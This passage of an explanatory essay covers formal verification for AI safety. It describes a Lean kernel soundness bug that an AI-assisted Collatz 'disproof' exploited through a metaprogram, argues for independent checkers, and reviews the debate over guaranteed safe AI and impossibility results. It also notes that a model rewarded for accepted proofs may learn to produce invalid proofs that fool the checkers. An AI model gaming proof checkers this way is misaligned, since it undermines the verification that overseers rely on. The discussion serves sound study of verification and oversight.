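*Who Watches the Watchers* reports a similar pattern in lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. An AI agent ran the library more than 105 million times on altered inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on, and a way to make lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified, stop working.

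### When the proof checker is wrong

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" he had produced with AI's help. Lean accepted it, and so did an older version of nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's original creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains how Lean and nanoda came to accept the disproof.

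The fault was in how Lean's kernel, the small program that checks finished proofs, handled nested data type definitions. A definition is nested when, for example, a tree consists of a value and a list of smaller trees. To process this definition, the kernel generates a helper type that combines the tree and the list. If a type has a parameter that none of its values use, that parameter disappears from the helper type. The kernel checked the helper type but not the missing parameter, so somebody could put an invalid expression there and use it to prove "false".

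Lean normally rejects such an expression before it reaches the kernel. The disproof used a metaprogram, a program that constructs definitions and proofs, to bypass this check and send the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but the older version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a data structure, nanoda did not check that the expression named the right type of structure. The disproof put an expression that named the wrong type in the place that Lean's kernel skipped, and nanoda accepted the expression.

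Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted that part of the code from it.

Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, and the kernel now checks these parameters. Lean's release notes (2026) advise people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well, and promise more work on testing and on independent checkers. The developers also added the trick to a public collection of test cases. In Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, an old version of the official kernel accepts the bad file, while the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject it.

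#### How much trust small kernels still deserve

According to Mario Carneiro, Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly because people kept finding soundness bugs in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features. They expected simplicity and several external checkers to prevent the same problem in Lean. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes that it has had soundness bugs too and may well have more (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, 2026).

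AI seems to be making these bugs easier to find. A week before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the Collatz bug, it did not affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* records a flaw that made the official kernel accept a bad proof that independent checkers rejected.

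Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug, because it takes a deliberately malformed definition. Two checkers, like separately written versions of a program, protect best if their faults are independent. But a person or an AI system can defeat that protection by searching for an invalid proof that both accept. A model rewarded for every accepted proof may end up doing this without anybody intending it.

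An independent check therefore remains useful, provided that both checkers are up to date and do not share code. The check should also list the axioms the proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The fault lay in compiled code the proof relied on, which had a bug in a function for cutting up text, and not in the kernel. Listing the theorem's axioms shows that its proof depends on compiled code.

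Tools without a small kernel require more trust. Dafny relies on an SMT solver, which is far larger and more complicated than a small kernel, and SMT solvers also have soundness bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how one misplaced check in a popular solver could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. The bugs in Lean are a reason to run additional checks, but not to prefer a tool whose results no separate program can check.

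### Models of the environment

The proof is valid, but it does not cover joggers, because the calculation behind the robot's 5.8 metres assumes that people walk. If somebody jogs towards the robot at 3 metres per second, the gap closes by 1.2 metres before the robot starts to brake and by another 4.16 metres while it slows to walking speed. A robot that responds at 5.8 metres therefore reaches walking speed when the person is only 0.44 metres away.

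A person could also step out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres from the robot. If the robot is travelling at 3 metres per second, it immediately violates its safety property, whatever its software does next. Any proof that a fast robot always satisfies the property must therefore assume something about where people can appear.

Engineers can account for people's behaviour without predicting it by using an over-approximation, a model that permits everything people might do and possibly more. If people in the model can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, a proof also covers those who walk, stop or turn round. The robot then has to respond at 7.36 metres. But a model that permits too much makes useful proofs impossible. If people could appear anywhere at any moment, the only safe robot would be one that never exceeded walking speed.

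### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to advanced AI systems. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that people can check. The proof shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

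In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even if they did, he argues, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the current state of the world to prove strong guarantees. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, so proving that a new molecule is harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

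In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a contributor to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that physicists do have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that engineers have built formal models of their fields on top of it. Another participant replies that nobody could use the fundamental laws alone to predict in detail how water freezes. In practice, engineers use a different approximation for each problem and add large safety margins to cover what they cannot model.

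These margins partly answer Dickson, because an over-approximation is a mathematical safety margin. A bridge designer does not need to know the position of every lorry if the bridge can carry the heaviest possible traffic. This works when people can state a limit, such as a maximum weight or running speed, that covers every detail they do not know.

Such a limit is much harder to find for an AI system that talks to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows a reader to respond to a message in any way, no message is provably safe. If it rules out some responses, somebody has to justify excluding them without a psychological equivalent of a top running speed.

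A program's effects on other software can be just as hard to specify. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, one participant imagines a program whose normal, harmless-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Proving that this cannot happen would require a description of every system the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs.

Agustín Martínez Suñe points out that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach does not have to guarantee zero failures. This makes the goal more realistic, but the limit still depends on the model, just as a simulated failure rate depends on the simulator. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong, a proven limit of one in a billion guarantees only that the probability of harm is below about one in a thousand. Improving the proof will not change that, because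 reducing the chance of a wrong model requires observations of the world.

Omohundro wants to protect software, hardware and cryptography from attacks by AI systems, and to have untrusted AI systems supply proofs along with their designs so that a simple checker can reject bad ones. These aims are narrower than proving that an AI system always behaves well. A critic in the same discussion calls his approach a partial solution at best, because a hostile system could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

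Dalrymple also directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to develop the approach. By 2026, the programme's call for proposals was about verified software for cybersecurity. The programme funds Donaldson's Keystone project, which needs a model of computers and networks but not of human society. The critics object least to this part of the plan. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though he does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. If these projects succeed, they will show that AI can make proofs about software affordable, but not whether anyone can model people well enough to prove that an AI system's advice is safe.

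### Arguments that verification is impossible

Some authors argue that proofs of AI safety are mathematically out of reach. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that deciding whether an AI system is safe is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, a single harmful input proves that a system is not safe. A coNP-complete problem is also as hard as any other problem in coNP. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem quickly.

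Yao assumes that the system is highly expressive, meaning that it can compute any yes-or-no function on some large set of inputs. Yao also counts the system as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any input. Under these assumptions the hardness claim is plausible, and it resembles the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

But a designer can choose a system that is easy to verify, as engineers do with the Simplex architecture. If a network outputs a speed *u* and the next line of code passes min(*u*, 1.4) to the motor, Yao's result does not apply to the combined system, which cannot output a speed above 1.4 metres per second even if the network can compute any function. Omohundro similarly answers arguments based on the halting problem by saying that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software if they design their own to be verifiable.

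Yao also claims that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. A line has zero area, so a dart thrown at random will almost certainly miss it, but anyone can choose a point on the line *y* = 0 by setting *y* to 0. Engineers likewise design systems rather than choosing them at random. For example, adding the speed limiter ensures that every possible setting of the network's weights satisfies the limit.

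The hardness result implies that, unless NP equals coNP, some safe systems have no short proof of safety. An operator who runs only systems that come with a checkable proof will therefore reject some that are safe. These may include the most capable ones, and Hatfield-Dodds considers verified software uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. Here too, designers can avoid the hard cases only by giving up some of what the system could otherwise do.

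The speed limiter works because a program can compare a speed with 1.4, but no such comparison exists for "harmful advice" or "a person in the aisle". Yao argues that people use machine learning in such cases because they cannot write down all the rules, yet providing examples that teach a safety rule completely would require knowing the whole rule in advance. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible and that no AI system can be safety-critical in the engineering sense.

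A network can learn to recognise people correctly from incomplete examples, even though the examples do not prove that it has. People can write down some safety rules, such as a speed limit, even if they cannot write down all of them. Yao reported in June 2025 that the core theorems were being checked in Lean. A successful check would confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that a real AI system, with its limiters and monitors, fits those definitions.
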